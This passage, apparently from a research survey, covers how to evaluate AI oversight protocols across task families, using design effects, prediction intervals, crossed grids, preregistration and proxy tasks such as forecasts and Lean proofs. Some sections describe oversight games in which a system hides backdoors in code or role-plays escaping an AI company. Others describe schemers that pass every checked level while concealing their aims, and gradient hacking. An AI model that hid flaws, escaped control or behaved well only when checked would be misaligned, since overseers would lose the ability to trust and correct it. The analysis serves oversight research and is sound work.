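Contamination distorts comparisons less than absolute scores. Talwar cites earlier research in which image-recognition models did worse on newly collected pictures than on a long-used benchmark, but ranked in nearly the same order. An old family might therefore still show which of two protocols is better while exaggerating how well both work. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a protocol needs to know how well it works.

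Burns and colleagues describe a subtler form of leakage that new questions don't remove. Their strong models had learned from text in which people do language tasks well, so the weak teacher only had to draw out abilities the models had already seen people demonstrate. A system with superhuman abilities may have acquired them in some other way, and they could be harder to draw out. People are good at chat, maths, coding and chess and write about all four at length, so switching between them can't test whether abilities acquired another way are harder to draw out.

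## How many families are needed, and how to arrange them

Chat, maths, coding and chess supply thousands of questions, but only four results for predicting how a method will do on a fifth family. Another thousand maths questions would make the maths score more precise but give almost no information about how much scores vary between families.

The unit to count depends on the claim. A developer who will only use a protocol on maths can count maths questions, but a claim about new families requires counting families. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about attempts to provoke harmful outputs. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, because the results depend on one another.

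### What a thousand questions are worth

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages. Their usual correction is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. For families of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of questions / design effect

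Here m is the number of questions per family, and ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between families. If ρ is 0, every question counts as a separate observation. If ρ is 1, all the questions in a family get the same result, so each family counts as only one observation.

With five families of 200 questions and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 questions carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. A ρ of 0.1 isn't extreme. With an average accuracy of 70%, it means the families' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points. For comparison, the Python-trained reward model in GENIES scored twice as high on US history as on the wrong-answer science questions.

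| Design, with ρ = 0.1 | Questions | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 families of 20 | 100 | 2.9 | 34 |
| 5 families of 200 | 1,000 | 20.9 | 48 |
| 5 families of 2,000 | 10,000 | 200.9 | 50 |
| 50 families of 20 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 345 |

With five families, the effective sample size cannot exceed 5 / 0.1 = 50, however many questions each family has. Twenty questions per family already reach most of that limit.

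If the 1,000 questions were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Clustering multiplies that margin by 4.6, the square root of the design effect, which gives about 13 points. This is still too narrow, because five families are too few to estimate the variation between them well. Using a t-distribution to allow for this gives about 18 points. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews the statistics for a benchmark of cultural values, cites a rule of thumb that the standard corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters.

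Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on real evaluations of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its true standard error was 3.05 times the estimate that treats questions as independent, so the test is only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so researchers have to measure the correction for each test. The clusters in these tests are small, whereas a task family can contain hundreds of questions, so even a low ρ can greatly reduce precision.

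Some AI evaluations already treat families this way. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, groups related software tasks into families. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), its researchers computed margins of error by repeatedly drawing families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. They also weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, also resamples whole families. It notes that METR's two releases, of 170 and 228 tasks, share 155 tasks, so they can't serve as independent replications.

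### Predicting the next family

The design effect describes how well a study measures the *average* over families. Someone about to use a protocol on one new family needs to know how far that family might be from the average. Medical researchers ask the same thing when they combine several trials of a treatment and want to predict its effect in the next hospital. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple *prediction interval* for this:

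prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and τ² is the variance of the true results between trials, or in our case between families. The multiplier t comes from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of families. Adding families shrinks SE towards zero but doesn't shrink τ², because τ² measures real differences between families.

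The two kinds of interval can lead to different conclusions. Higgins and colleagues combined 14 studies of whether people with eating disorders find it harder to switch between tasks. On average they did, and the interval for the average difference ran from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations. But the prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74, which just includes zero.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide results from four very different oversight tasks, which they set up as games between an overseer and a stronger AI system:

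- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the overseers.
- In *Debate*, which follows the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, the judge is the overseer.
- In *Backdoor Code*, the system hides a malfunction in a program that still passes its normal tests, and the overseer has to notice it.
- In *Wargames*, the system role-plays an attempt to escape from a fictional AI company, the overseer tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

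They rated the players with *Elo scores*, which come from chess. If the system's rating in a game is higher than the overseer's by some gap, the overseer's chance of winning is:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

Each model also had a general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how skill at each game rose with general Elo, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general Elo points above the overseer. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Oversight succeeds only if every step does, and they used the number of steps that worked best.

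Debate came out highest, at 51.7%, followed by Mafia at 13.5%, Backdoor Code at 10.0% and Wargames at 9.4%. What do these four rates suggest about a fifth game? Computing the interval directly on percentages would give a lower end below zero, so it is better to convert them to log-odds first, using ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Game | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | −1.86 |
| Debate | 51.7% | 0.07 |
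| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | −2.20 |
| Wargames | 9.4% | −2.27 |

The average is −1.56, which corresponds to 17%, and the standard deviation is 1.10. If we treat the four rates as exact, τ is 1.10 and SE is half that, 0.55, so the square root in the formula is 1.23. For exact results, the usual multiplier with k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom is 3.18. The interval is −1.56 ± 3.92, or −5.48 to 2.36. Converted back to rates, it runs from 0.4% to 91%.

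So the results from four games are compatible with almost any result on the fifth. Using the more cautious k − 2 of Higgins and colleagues widens the interval to 0.1%–98%. The rates for a gap of 400 are also extrapolations, because the models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no overseer faced a system more than 274 points above it.

Extra families would help at first. The next table keeps the same average and standard deviation and changes only the number of games:

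| Games | 95% prediction interval for one new game |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% to 98% |
| 4 | 0.4% to 91% |
| 8 | 1.3% to 77% |
| 20 | 1.9% to 69% |
| Unlimited | 2.4% to 64% |

The interval narrows considerably between three games and eight, but hardly at all beyond 20. Eight to ten families therefore seems a sensible minimum for this purpose. Beyond that, the interval stays wide because of real differences between the games, and a team can narrow it only by finding out why they differ.

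A narrow interval from a few families can also be misleading. If Engels and colleagues had left out Debate, the same calculation would have given an interval from 4% to 26%, because the other three rates are so similar. Debate's rate, 51.7%, is far outside that interval. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. A 95% prediction interval covers 95% of new results only on average over many repetitions of the whole study. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all new results and a minority cover far fewer, and nobody can tell from a single interval which kind it is. Newer methods, such as the one Kronthaler and Held (2025) present in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, typically achieve 95% coverage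 on average with more than three studies, but they don't guarantee it for any single interval.

### Drawn like the old ones

The calculation assumes that the new family comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Higgins and colleagues call this *exchangeability*. Before seeing any results, the researcher expects the families to differ but has no reason to expect any particular one to score higher. The assumption fails if a known feature of the families affects their scores.

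It fails for the four games. Engels and colleagues note that a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other three games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing, and it was predictably the highest rate. For a fifth game in which guessing rarely works, the interval from the other three games would be more relevant, although three is very few.

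A prediction interval assumes that a new family comes from the same pool as the tested ones, and a distinct family is deliberately chosen to break that assumption. For example, if a protocol relies on catching false statements, testing it on twenty families full of false statements might give a high average and a narrow prediction interval. That interval wouldn't predict how well the protocol works on a family in which the dishonest side only leaves out information.

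Higgins and colleagues allow for a weaker assumption, that families are exchangeable once the analysis accounts for their known features. This requires families that are labelled for those features and vary in each one independently. The four games aren't much use for this. Debate differs from Wargames in the odds of guessing right, what the overseer lacks, how the system can deceive it, and length, and four results are too few to separate the effects of these four differences.

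### A small grid

A *crossed design* separates them by using every combination of a few properties. The natural ones here are how hard the answers are to check, what the overseer lacks, and what deception the task permits. With two levels of each, there are eight combinations, or *cells*.

Suppose a team is testing debate on questions about engineering accidents, and builds all eight families from the same collection of accident reports. The correct answer rests on either a short argument or a long one. The overseer either hasn't seen the report, or has read it but isn't an engineer. Finally, the debaters can either say what they like, or an engineer first removes every false statement, so that a dishonest debater can mislead only by omission. With invented numbers, the overseer's accuracy might be:

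| Accuracy (%) | Report hidden | Expertise missing |
|---|---|---|
| False statements possible, short argument | 88 | 84 |
| False statements possible, long argument | 80 | 76 |
| Omissions only, short argument | 62 | 58 |
| Omissions only, long argument | 54 | 50 |

The team could hold out a single cell, such as the one in the bottom right corner, and develop the protocol on the other seven. Those seven cover long arguments, missing expertise and omissions, both individually and in pairs, so the held-out cell tests only whether the protocol can handle all three together. The team can also predict its score from the other cells. Long arguments lower the score by 8 points, missing expertise by 4 and omissions by 26, so if the effects add up, the held-out cell should score 88 − 38 = 50. A score of 30 would mean that the combination causes an additional problem.

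Holding out a whole level is a tougher test. The team would develop the protocol on only the top four cells, then test it on the bottom four. The top four provide no evidence about the effect of omissions, so no prediction interval based on them can account for it. In this example, average accuracy falls from 82% to 56%. A team that had held out only the corner cell would have been adjusting its protocol to omissions throughout development.

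A team without a grid might develop the protocol on the easiest family and hold out one that differs in every way. The score would fall from 88% to 50%, and the team would know that the protocol doesn't generalize but not why. It might then spend months helping overseers follow long arguments, which account for only 8 of the 38 points lost. Three more families, each with one change from the first, would have scored 80%, 84% and 62% and pointed to omissions as the main cause.

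### Evidence from pictures and puzzles

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have used such designs for years. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained over 2,000 image models to predict properties such as an object's size, colour and position. One test used new combinations of values that had each appeared in training. Another included values beyond the training range, such as objects larger than any in the training images.

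On a set of computer-generated celebrity faces, new combinations lowered scores only slightly, while values outside the training range lowered them more. On photographs of real objects, both caused large drops. Researchers therefore have to test new combinations to find out whether they are easy or very hard. When only one property was outside its training range, the models got that property wrong, usually by guessing too close to the training average, but did nearly as well as usual on the others. Changing one property at a time therefore showed exactly where the models failed. An overseer's failures may not be so separate, since an overseer confused by a long argument could also get worse at noticing omissions.

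When a property has a natural order, it matters whether the held-out values fall between the development values or beyond them. A protocol developed on arguments of 5 and 20 steps has an easier test at 10 steps than at 40. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) built both kinds of test from one set of visual puzzles, either training on every second value of a property like size and testing on the values between, or training on the lower half and testing on the upper half. According to Schott and colleagues, values between the known ones were generally easier than values beyond them. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out that position makes no difference for properties without an order. Types of deception have no obvious order, so a held-out type is neither between nor beyond the types used in development.

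A *checkerboard* arrangement, in which alternate cells go to development and testing, takes fewer resources. *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs* (2019) used one for images, so that every test image had five training images that differed from it in just one feature. In the accident grid, four cells would go to each side, and each test cell would have three development cells one change away. This would test new combinations thoroughly, but it would not test new levels, because both sides would include every level.

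A team can also hold out two things at once. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* separates predictions for drug pairs with one drug new to the model from predictions for pairs with two. The second case is closer to what happens when one patient takes two newly approved drugs. For oversight, a family with both a new gap and a new kind of deception may likewise be more realistic, but it is best to try each change separately first.

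### Noise in a grid

In the accident grid, all eight families contribute to the estimate of each effect. The effect of omissions, for example, is the average of the top four cells minus the average of the bottom four. Testing one change at a time with the same precision would take sixteen families, four for the starting point and four for each of the three changes. The grid needs fewer families as long as the effects are roughly additive.

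But each cell contains only one family, and families differ in ways the labels don't capture. If families with identical labels had a standard deviation of 14 points, the margin of error on each effect would be about 28 points, and even the 26-point drop from omissions could be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin would be about 10. Building all the families from the same accident reports is meant to keep this variation small. However, the results might then apply only to accident reports, so a second grid on another subject would be a good use of any remaining money.

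Some cells may also be impossible to fill. If the overseer can read the whole source, for instance, a debater gains little by misquoting it. Leaving a cell empty is better than filling it with a family that lacks the property.

### Many narrow families or a few deep ones

Building a new family costs money before anyone answers a question, because someone has to find sources, write instructions and look for shortcuts. If this costs F, and each further question costs c, the most precise average for a given budget comes from using

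questions per family = √[(F / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If a new family costs as much as 100 questions and ρ is 0.1, the best number of questions per family is 30. For slightly less than the cost of five families of 200 questions each, a team could have 11 families of 30. Those 330 questions are worth about 85 independent ones, compared with 48 for the 1,000 questions in the five larger families. Using 200 questions per family makes sense only if a new family costs as much as about 4,400 questions.

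Narrow families are less useful for finding out what went wrong. If half of the answers in a family of 30 are wrong, its rejection rate is based on 15 answers and has a margin of error of about 25 points. But a distinct family can often be small. If the overseer should score 80% when it tracks the truth and 50% when it relies on a shortcut, 30 questions are usually enough to distinguish the two.

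The larger danger is that a team with a limited budget will favour tasks that are cheap to score. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to measure how long their tasks take people. Most of METR's longer tasks come from a set of 189 tasks in 78 very narrow families. But according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks it estimates at eight hours or more. METR also acknowledges that, unlike real work, its tasks are scored automatically and have a clearly defined scope.

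Automatic scoring isn't a big problem when measuring what AI agents can do, but it matters more for oversight because fifty families that a program can score may all belong in the easy half of the grid. A reasonable compromise is to use narrow families for most cells and spend heavily on one or two families whose answers take experts days to check, although this makes the overall average less precise.

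Comparing two protocols takes fewer families than finding out how well either works. If both run on the same families, each family's difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out, which is why Miller recommends analysing the differences directly. If the two protocols' scores correlate at 0.5 across families, using the same families halves the variance of the comparison, but it doesn't narrow either protocol's prediction interval.

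### Labels before results

Every calculation so far depends on where one family ends and the next begins, and people can nearly always redraw these boundaries after seeing the results. Engels and colleagues also ran Debate on four datasets. On three of them, better models made better judges, but on BoolQ performance was mostly flat. Counting the four datasets as one family would give the study four families, while counting them separately would give it seven, and the prediction interval would change.

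Labels are even easier to adjust. If the true scores of eight families vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 14 points, the top four will beat the bottom four by about 20 points on average. Eight families can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and an inventive researcher can probably think of a property that fits the split by score. The researcher would then report that the protocol fails when, say, the evidence is indirect.

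*Preregistration*, which means publishing hypotheses and plans before running an experiment, guards against this. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends it to discourage researchers from inventing hypotheses in hindsight or reporting only the experiments that worked. The paper also suggests that researchers who can't say in advance which settings they will use state how they will choose them. Kaur wants evaluators to publish their categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before anyone decides whether to release a model.

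For held-out families, the record should include each family's boundaries, its labels, and the score that each explanation predicts. The prediction for the shortcut matters most, because a team that already knows the results can too easily decide that the shortcut would have failed if the overseers passed, or that the family was unfair if they didn't. In the accident grid, a team that suspected its overseers of only catching false statements could record that this shortcut predicts accuracy near 50% in all four omission cells. The invented scores of 50% to 62% would fit that prediction fairly well.

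A team can do this and still use data to check whether families really differ, if it works in stages. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes a two-phase protocol, with the first phase completed before any training or validation. It distinguishes examining a dataset's properties from modelling how those properties relate to the outcome. An oversight team could similarly set aside some questions from each family and measure how well overseers do on them without the oversight protocol, or with the missing facts supplied. It would use those results to assign the labels, publish the labels, and only then run the oversight protocol on the remaining questions.

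Some labels will still turn out to be wrong, as when probes treated forgery and white lies as nearly the same thing. The team should then report the results under the original labels first and offer the new grouping as a hypothesis. They need new families to test that hypothesis, because it came from results on the old ones.

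## From tasks with known answers to systems no one can check

Every task family used to test oversight has an answer key, but the tasks that oversight is ultimately meant for may not. If they do not, they differ from every test family in at least one way. A team cannot remove this difference by choosing other families, and prediction intervals do not account for it.

An overseer who never sees the answer key would do equally well on two tasks that differed only in whether somebody knew the answers. But tasks with known answers tend to have other things in common, and a result may depend on any of them. Their questions are usually clear, their wrong answers often contain an error that somebody can point to, and the AI system has probably trained on similar tasks with correct feedback.

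### Three claims behind a proxy

Anthropic hopes that if its research agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, people could use those methods to train agents to judge "fuzzier" research tasks. This argument uses a task people can score as a proxy for one they can't.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine such arguments. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A developer might instead train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that this makes it good at designing new ones. According to Bowkis and colleagues, that hope rests on three claims:

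1. Doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
2. This connection survives the move from training to deployment.
3. Performance itself survives that move.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss proxies for training, but anyone who uses a held-out family as evidence about tasks no one can check has to rely on much the same claims.

The connection between proxy and true task is the hardest to establish. If the existing honesty tests don't measure honesty well, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. Researchers can measure such connections only between tasks with known answers, and the results are mixed. For example, the best method from Anthropic's agents carried over well from chat to maths but much less well to coding. Because results can vary this much between checkable subjects, researchers need a separate argument that a method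 will carry over to a subject no one can check.

Even a real connection can disappear as systems improve. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, so the same details would be only weak evidence that the alibi is true.

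Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to deployment, because developers can keep training on data from deployment. That seems right for the third claim, which a team can also test directly by mixing questions with known answers into the system's ordinary work. But training on deployment data doesn't help much with the second claim, because deployment produces plenty of examples of the true task but no reliable labels for them. Further training could just reward whatever people approve of.

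### What convenient datasets leave out

Researchers can make a proxy more like the true task by adding features that the true task will have to questions with known answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) does this for methods meant for tasks beyond human ability. *Unsupervised elicitation* tries to draw out a model's knowledge without correct labels, for instance by finding a direction in its activations that separates contradictory statements. *Easy-to-hard* methods train on easy questions with correct labels and then apply the result to hard ones.

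Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets for testing these methods are convenient in three ways: no feature is more salient to the model than truth, the training set has about as many right answers as wrong ones, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties and tested the methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

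| Difficulty added | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A salient feature other than truth | Choose the correct one of two maths solutions, when a character in the prompt agrees with one picked at random | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| A salient feature other than truth | Say whether a political statement is true | All methods but one type of ensemble followed the statement's political leaning more than its truth |
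| Unbalanced training data | Rank malicious computer commands below safe ones, after training on 99% or 100% safe examples | No method using these examples exceeded an AUC of 0.75 |
| Questions without a definite answer | Score maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths |

The size of the first effect depended on the feature. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense did so by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a character is more salient to the model. A team that had tested only punctuation would have concluded that its method was robust.

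The effect of imbalance was also hard to predict. Two of the unsupervised methods did as well as usual, or better, when every maths solution in the training set was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right. On the computer commands, an easy-to-hard method avoided the problem because it never used the unbalanced examples. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

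The researchers also tried combining several predictors and adding easy labelled questions to unsupervised training. Both helped in some cases, but no method reliably overcame any of the three difficulties. The tests were also somewhat lenient, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", which someone using the probe on an uncheckable task would have to guess.

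Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model, and the models answered without reasoning first. Mixing school maths with political opinions is also artificial, and some methods could tell the two sources apart. But the results are strong evidence that good scores on the usual datasets can overstate how well a method works. On a real task beyond human ability, nobody would see the drop. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where its failure could stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

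The design of held-out families may be more useful than the scores on them. Each of these datasets differs from the usual ones in a way that lets researchers test a rival explanation, such as that the method finds whatever feature is most salient. All of them also have answer keys, so researchers can study at least some features of uncheckable tasks on tasks that people can check.

### Climbing a ladder

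Researchers could also approach uncheckable tasks gradually. Carlsmith imagines that people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers could train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2, which would give some evidence about how it would do on level 3. The easy-to-hard studies found that success tends to decline as the gap in difficulty grows, so small steps are sensible.

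A more demanding version would use a longer series of levels, all with known answers. The team supervises the system on levels 1 and 2, publishes a prediction for level 3, checks it, and then uses the first three levels to predict the fourth. For an overseer, the prediction should give the acceptance rate and the rejection rate separately. The rejection rate can fall when a stronger model writes the answers, so using answers from several models of increasing strength would show whether it falls steadily, and so predictably, or all at once.

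Five successful steps in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45% per step, unless the team also understands why its predictions work. At that rate, the team would still see five straight successes about 5% of the time.

Carlsmith notes that the argument doesn't work on schemers, systems that hide their aims in order to gain power later. Such a system would do well on every level that it expected people to check. Suppose we start with a 10% probability that a system is of this kind and would pass every checkable level, and a 90% probability that it is honest and would pass each level with probability 0.9. After five passes:

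P(schemer) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.16

The passes slightly raise the probability that the system is scheming. Whatever the exact numbers, passing more checkable levels can't be evidence against scheming as long as a schemer is at least as likely to pass as an honest system.

The ladder can also fail when the system isn't acting strategically. Training may have taught the system to produce answers that graders like. At levels where graders catch every mistake, this is the same as producing right answers. The two differ only at levels where graders start to miss mistakes, and at those levels there is no longer an answer key.

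A sudden change in the system causes a different problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a new model that learns *gradient hacking*, or deliberately influencing its own training. All earlier research that assumed models couldn't do this would fail at once. The levels of a ladder also share assumptions, so a twentieth successful level offers no more protection against such a change than the fifth did.

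Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it, and suggests supplementing the ladder with tools for reading a system's thoughts and motives. If researchers could rule out scheming with these tools, the ladder would become much better evidence. But lie detectors have a similar problem, because researchers can test them only on lies they can recognise by other means.

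A simpler precaution is to find out whether the system can tell checkable tasks from uncheckable ones. If it can't, it has no way to behave well only on the tasks people can check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing on completed research that appeared after a model's training data ends. The experimenters would know how such a project turned out, but to the model it should look like an open question.

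For some purposes, the ladder also needs only a few steps. Carlsmith wants AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and much of that work is within a step or two of what people can judge. An overseer for a system far beyond any expert would need many more steps, and probably several that nobody could check.

### Tasks where AI already outperforms people

Most sandwiching experiments use a system whose ability falls between that of lay people and experts. On some tasks, AI now does better than all the people available, but researchers can still establish the truth by other means. These tasks are closer to the situation that oversight is meant for.

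Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used one such task to test an unsupervised method. The method searches for a set of labels D that a pretrained model finds coherent, by maximising

score = α × Σ log P(label of example i | example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can infer each label from the others. The second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

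For the superhuman task, the researchers took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was by the man. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the answers were known. Five human annotators got 60% of 100 test pairs right. A model trained on the method's own labels reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% reached by a model trained on the true answers.

With 100 pairs, the human score has a margin of error of about ten points, but the model was still clearly better. This is good evidence that a method can draw out an ability that people lack. It is weaker evidence about oversight protocols, because nobody was trying to judge the model's answers. An overseer who accepted every answer would score about 80%, so a protocol would have to beat that figure. The task may also be a poor fit for debate. People probably do poorly because the clues are faint and scattered, so a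 debater may have no decisive passage to quote.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also built a task on which their method was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems and defined the better one as whichever mentioned the sun. The model was asked only which poem was better, so it had no way to discover this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. If what people want from a superhuman system, like this preference, is not already a prominent concept in the model, success on the blog posts is no evidence that the method can elicit it.

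When the researchers later used the method to train a general assistant, they no longer had true answers for most of its tasks. They scored its responses with another reward model, which again raises the question of whether that model judges well.

### Forecasts

Forecasting provides superhuman tasks whose answers nobody knows yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems now probably match superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

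*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports an experiment with less specialised forecasters. It used 30 technology projects that had launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking. The correlations for the human evaluators, who included 346 managers and three trained investors, ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. With only 30 projects, the model's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87.

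Combining human and AI forecasts didn't beat the best model either. This suggests that an overseer would struggle to improve on a system that forecasts better than they do, although combining forecasts wasn't an oversight protocol. The obvious next experiment is to have two such models argue for different rankings before the managers, then wait for the actual outcomes.

Forecasts have an advantage over other test families because models can't have memorised the answers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), which tests a procedure for deliberation among small models, includes sports forecasts partly because the results didn't exist when the models gave their judgments.

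Forecasting questions also give an overseer a shortcut when they come with a prediction-market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the ForecastBench questions that include one. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none did reliably better. An overseer could therefore look skilled by siding with whichever debater was closer to the price. Hiding the price, or choosing questions that have no market, would make a distinct family.

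Outcomes are also a noisy form of ground truth. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 70% was still right. Researchers can score forecasts by squared error, but small differences in accuracy are hard to detect. On events with a true probability of 70%, the average squared error of someone who says 70% is only 0.01 lower than that of someone who says 60%. It takes more than 300 independent questions to distinguish that advantage from chance.

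The questions that matter most for decisions are harder to resolve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody observes both outcomes. The post reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems have improved since, and the institute is preparing a new test. Still, the result is a rare measurement of the step that the proxy argument depends on, from questions that are easy to settle to closely related ones that are harder to settle.

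### Computer-checked proofs

AI systems have recently solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and some of their proofs come with a version in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. An experimenter could withhold the formal version and show the overseer only the ordinary written proof. The overseer would have to judge an argument that few people can follow, while the experimenter would know whether the theorem was true. Elasky and colleagues did something similar with programs. Their overseer couldn't see the tests used to decide whether a program was right.

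No published study seems to have tested an oversight protocol in this way on AI proofs of open problems. The closest is probably *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude models prove theorems, mostly from public collections of competition-style problems, and write each step in both ordinary language and Lean. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes were genuine. Lean then checked the formal steps, while the overseers, all AI models, saw only the ordinary-language versions.

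The test set had 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs, and an overseer got credit for a proof only if it judged every step correctly. An overseer that accepted every step would therefore have scored 50%. A small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 48.2% before training and 74.7% after training on similar proofs labelled by Lean. Four leading commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3% without special training.

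All four commercial models misjudged the same 26 proofs. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared fewer than one on average. The models may have the same weakness, which would be worrying for anyone who plans to use models to check one another. But the labels could also be wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model review 60 steps labelled as mathematical errors, and it rated 26 of them as sound. The researchers think that the mathematics was right in most of these 26 steps and only the Lean version had failed.

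Problems of this kind would affect the harder experiment too. Even when the formal statement matches the original claim, a formal check says less about a written proof than one might expect:

- The written proof can be wrong even if the theorem is true. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), human evaluators judged only 49% of written proofs correct when they came with Lean code that had no added assumptions or gaps, and 11% when the code had them.
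- A formal proof may take a different route. If the written argument goes from a to b and then from b to c, proving that a implies c doesn't show that either step is valid, as *FaithSieve* (2026) notes.
- Failing to find a formal proof doesn't make a claim false. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lists other causes, including a search that runs out of time.

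A workable design would therefore ask the overseer whether the *statement* is true. It would pair a new, formally proved theorem with a slightly altered version that has been formally disproved. An AI system would argue for each statement, and mathematicians from other fields, or weaker models, would judge whether it is true from the arguments alone, in consultancy and in debate. The researchers would have to run the experiment before publishing either result, since anyone who had heard about the theorem would know the answer.

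A family of mathematical proof tasks would combine a large reasoning gap with reliable ground truth, which almost no existing family does. Its weakness is that mathematics is unusually exact. A protocol that exposes a false step in a proof might not help overseers find the flaw in a research plan where every statement is reasonable but the conclusion is wrong.

### Does checkability make a family unrepresentative?

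Someone could object that the same is true of every family with an answer key. The features that make a task checkable would also make it easy to oversee, so adding more such tasks would only repeat the mistake.

This objection has some force in fields where a wrong answer usually contains a *witness*, an error that someone can verify from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample or a failed test. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) identify this property and use it to compare models without an answer key. They count an answer as correct if no critic can establish an error in it, or show that it is too obscure to check, within a fixed budget. An established error proves that the answer is wrong, but an answer that survives every critic may still be wrong.

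Debate relies on witnesses too, because the honest debater needs something to point to. Most checkable task families have plenty of witnesses, but many research judgments may not. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that when an AI system says a paper is missing an important idea and names it, a researcher can usually verify this, but can't verify the system's claim that nothing is missing.

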